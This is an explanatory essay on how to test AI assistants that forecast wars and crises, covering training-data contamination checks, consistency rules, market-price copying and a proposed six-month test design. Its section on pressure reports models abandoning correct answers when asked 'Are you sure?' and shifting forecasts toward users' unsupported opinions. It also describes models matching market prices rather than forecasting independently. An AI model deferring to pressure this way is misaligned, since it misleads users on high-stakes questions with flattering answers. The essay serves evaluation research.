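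The usual check for memorised answers compares a model's scores before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four still failed, because models legitimately know more about the period just before their data end. They propose looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the date the data end, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes. Asking about events that haven't happened yet is simpler and safer, although it means waiting for the outcomes.

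### Copying the market

A model can forecast well by copying people's existing forecasts. ForecastBench shows some models the prediction-market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that 26 of GPT-4.5's 122 forecasts matched the price exactly and that the median difference was half a percentage point. The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation, because any good forecaster will agree with the market about events that are nearly certain.

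In July 2026 Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the newest top systems also relied on market prices. The following month, Dominus found that no entry demonstrably beat the market price, and also measured how close the forecasts were to it. For one of the 30 highest-ranked entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a point of a market price. Dominus points out that this resemblance doesn't prove copying. Superforecasters had seen prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

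An assistant that uses a good market price can give the user a better answer, but testers then learn little about how it would handle a border dispute that nobody bets on. ForecastBench's own models did much worse without the price, so testers should include questions that have no market and block market websites for some of the questions that do.

Where a price exists, they can measure what the assistant adds to it, as *Forecast-Dojo* does:

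gain = ln(assistant's probability for the outcome) − ln(market's probability for the outcome)

If the assistant gives war a 20% chance and the market gives it 10%, the assistant's gain in log score over the market is 0.69 if war breaks out and −0.12 if it doesn't. An assistant that copies the market price always has a gain of zero.

### Consistency between related answers

Some errors are visible before anyone knows the outcome. A war that starts by June has also started by December, so war by June can't be more likely than war by December. Suppose an assistant gives a 30% chance of war by June and a 20% chance by December, and will trade contracts at those prices, each paying a dollar if war starts by its date. A bettor could sell it a June contract for 30 cents, buy a December contract from it for 20, and gain at least 10 cents whatever happened.

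Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They asked models related questions separately and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee from their answers. Answers failed if they were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed, with war examples added for illustration.

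| Rule | Example | Failures on platform questions | Failures on news-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event can't be likelier than one it implies | War by June, war by December | 27% | 18% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | War by June, no war by June | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording doesn't change the probability | "Will war start?", "Will war break out?" | 56% | 53% |
| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | A strike, retaliation if it happens, and both | 41% | 66% |

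o1-mini is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models gave consistent probabilities to outcomes of the same event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. That may be easier than staying consistent across separate conversations about a war.

Consistency is only partial evidence of accuracy. An assistant that answers 50% to everything passes the tests of opposites and rewording. Across the models that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested, failures on the conditional rule correlated strongly with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Correcting a model's answers to satisfy one rule did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate.

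Poor forecasts can also pass the deadline rule easily. An assistant that gives a 10% chance of war by June and 10% by December obeys the rule but leaves no chance of war starting in between. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has its forecasting model compare several time spans, and suggests that 40% over a year might go with 10% over three months. If the risk were steady, 40% over a year would mean about 12% over three months.

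### Pressure and loaded wording

Researchers have tested the effect of pressure more systematically than The Jerusalem Post did. In *Not One Belief* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models and found that they gave in more often when a user's claim was harder to verify, while the style of pressure made almost no difference. Forecasts may be especially easy to sway because nobody can verify in advance that war will start next month, although the clearest results came from questions about facts and puzzles.

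Testers can measure how far a forecast moves when a user states an opinion. *BASIL* (2025) adds a user's opinion to a question and compares the model's new probability with what Bayes's rule would support. If an assistant raises its estimate from 10% to 25% because a user insists that war is coming, the odds triple from 1:9 to 1:3, so the assistant has treated such insistence as three times as common before wars as at other times.

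Some test users should insist that war is coming and others that it isn't, without offering evidence. If the estimate shifts toward each user's opinion, the assistant is agreeing with them instead of forecasting. The test also needs a user who brings relevant news, such as a confirmed mobilisation, because otherwise an assistant that never changed its estimate would pass.

Similar pairs of questions can reveal political bias. One user might ask whether a country will "defend its border" and another whether it will "launch an invasion", with the same resolution criteria for both. The assistant should give both the same probability. The paraphrase test of Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues does not address partisan wording, so its failure rates don't measure this bias.

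Testers should also compare how firmly the assistant words its claims. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages that each called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. Background knowledge can justify this difference, because the evidence for the first claim is far stronger. But if testers attribute the same invented intelligence report to two rival governments, and nothing in the governments' track records justifies treating them differently, the assistant should treat both reports with equal caution.

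### A small test

A small team could combine these methods over six months. On 1 January it would use a fixed rule to choose 50 crises from different regions, including some quiet rivalries. For each crisis, it would set a number of deaths suited to that conflict and ask the assistant whether fighting will kill more people than that by 31 March and by 30 June.

| Part of the test | What the assistant receives | What the team checks |
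|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | The question in a user's words, in three fresh conversations | Five readers' probabilities against the outcome |
| Percentage | The same question with a request for a number | Whether the number matches the readers' interpretation |
| Deadlines | The March and June questions in separate conversations | Whether the probability rises plausibly with time |
| Wording | Neutral, reversed and partisan versions | Whether the probabilities agree |
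| Pressure | "Are you sure?", a user expecting war, a user expecting peace, and real news | Whether only the news changes the estimate |

Before it begins, the team should write down how questions will be resolved, how refusals will be treated and what score counts as a pass. It should also score the base rate and any market prices on the same questions. The checks on wording and pressure would produce results within days, so the developer could fix problems before the first outcomes arrive.

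The outcomes would reveal only large errors. If the assistant gave every crisis a 20% chance of passing the threshold by June and the true rate was 5%, about 42 independent crises would be enough to detect the mistake. Fifty crises would be too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 2% rate. At a true rate of 2%, an average of one crisis in the fifty would pass the threshold, and more than a third of the time none would.

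One regional war could dominate the six months, and the developer might replace the model before they end. Paid readers might interpret a reply more calmly than someone living near the border, and their answers wouldn't show whether that person would leave. Comparing the assistant with a similar model might not reveal a mistake that both make. In the prediction-market study by Li and colleagues, the errors of different Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on events after the training cutoff. The test would also miss a war between two countries that weren't on the list.
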